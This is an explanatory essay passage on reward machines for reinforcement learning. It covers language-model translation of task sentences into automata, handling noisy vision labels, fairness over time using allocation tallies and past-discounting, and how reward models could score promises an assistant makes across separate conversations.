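Many people who couldn't write an automaton could describe a task in a sentence. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the sentence into an automaton. One such sentence asks for all six objects in a grid, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. The language model lists the events to watch for, then writes a reward machine that uses them.

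Parac and colleagues made 120 attempts to produce a machine and compared each result with a machine that experts had written. In 114 cases, the machine treated every sequence of events the same way the experts' machine did. The other six were malformed, a fault that software can often catch before training. When the experts supplied the list of events, all 120 matched the experts' machines.

These error rates are low, but the sentences already name the objects and their order. "Keep your promises" names no events, and two experts might well write different machines for it. Parac and colleagues also trained their agents on the experts' machines, so the success rates below don't include translation errors.

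The same model had to recognise the events in images. With a Markov reward, a mistake in one image affects one step, but a reward machine that moves to the wrong memory state may stay wrong until the task ends. A detector that errs independently on 2% of steps has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps. Parac and colleagues therefore keep a probability for each memory state. They also use background knowledge, such as the fact that a locked drawer can't be opened, to discount detections that conflict with it. With 2% of the labels deliberately flipped, agents completed the six-object task 79% of the time, compared with 55% when the machine treated every label as correct.

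This doesn't make up for a detector that often fails. When a robot had to shut a drawer and a window and lock both, it succeeded 53% of the time with the model's labels and 97% with correct ones. Dividing the work still seems to help. Without added noise, agents with a reward machine completed the six-object task 98% of the time, while agents whose reward came from asking the vision model about the whole task almost never did. The method still needs some correctly labelled images to measure how often the detector errs.

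### Fairness over time

With fairness, for example, we have a lot to learn from people before we can choose what an agent should remember. Alamdari and colleagues divide the problem into a record of how each person has done so far, a rule for turning these records into a score, and a choice of when to check fairness. People may agree on the record but disagree about the rule.

The table shows three ways of sending the 80,000 doses from their earlier example to two countries, A and B, at 20,000 a month. "Lead" means how many thousand more doses A has received than B by the end of each month.

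| Who receives the doses | A's lead, month by month | Total of the gaps | Total with B's leads subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 20, 40, 20, 0 | 80 | 80 |
| A, B, B, A | 20, 0, −20, 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Both, every month | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule in the third column counts every month of inequality as unfair. The rule in the last column lets B's month ahead make up for A's, as one of Alamdari and colleagues' measures does. Both rules need the same running tally, but they differ on whether the second plan is as fair as the third. In principle, a designer could ask people to compare those two plans and learn from their answers which rule they use. Alamdari and colleagues chose their rules themselves, so their experiments test whether an agent can learn to be fair by a given standard.

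In one experiment, an agent runs a shop that bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers, who come and go. After each step, the agent earns the sum of $\log(n_i + 1)$, where $n_i$ is the number of doughnuts that customer $i$ has had. A customer's first doughnut raises this sum by 0.69 and her fourth by only 0.22, so the best choice depends on earlier ones. The tally of doughnuts per customer can take about 97 million values, so the agent learns from each step as if the tally had been different, much as agents with reward machines reuse experience. It did better than agents that had the tally but didn't reuse experience, and than a recurrent network that had to form its own memory. The results were the same in a simulation of a bank that lent to two groups and had to make a 10% profit.

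*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) limits the memory by letting past allocations fade. If each doughnut loses a tenth of its weight per round, a child who gets one every round has a tally that never exceeds 10. But a doughnut that another child missed 22 rounds ago counts only a tenth as much as one she missed today. That may be acceptable for doughnuts, since people let small grievances go, but a debt that faded at the same rate would soon hardly be worth repaying.

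### Promises between conversations

Language models avoid Anna's problem within a single conversation. Kim and colleagues note that researchers already use transformers as reward models for text. Such a model can give one score to the prompt and the whole answer together, so $G$ in the comparison formula is no longer a sum over steps. It can score a text in which the agent keeps a loan differently from one in which the agent keeps a gift, as people do.

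The problem can return in a long conversation if a designer scores each reply separately and adds up the scores. If the scorer reads only the latest exchange, a promise in the second reply can't affect the score of the twentieth. Letting the scorer read the whole conversation so far each time solves this, but over twenty exchanges it then has to read 210 exchanges in total instead of 20.

An assistant may have no record of earlier conversations. Suppose it promises Ben on Monday that it will be blunt about his next draft, and on Friday he pastes the draft into a new conversation. Unless the system stored the promise, the assistant receives the same text it would get from a user who never asked for bluntness. If most users prefer gentle comments, training will favour gentle comments for everyone, just as the agent that saw mostly gifts learnt to keep every coin.

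Storing a note for the assistant is only part of the solution. The reward model and the people who compare the answers also need the note, because somebody who sees only Friday's text can't tell a kept promise from rudeness. The experiments with memory described above don't show how well this would work, because Early and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Parac and colleagues all used games or simulated robots, where everything the reward depended on happened within one episode. A test for Ben's case would need judges who had read both conversations.
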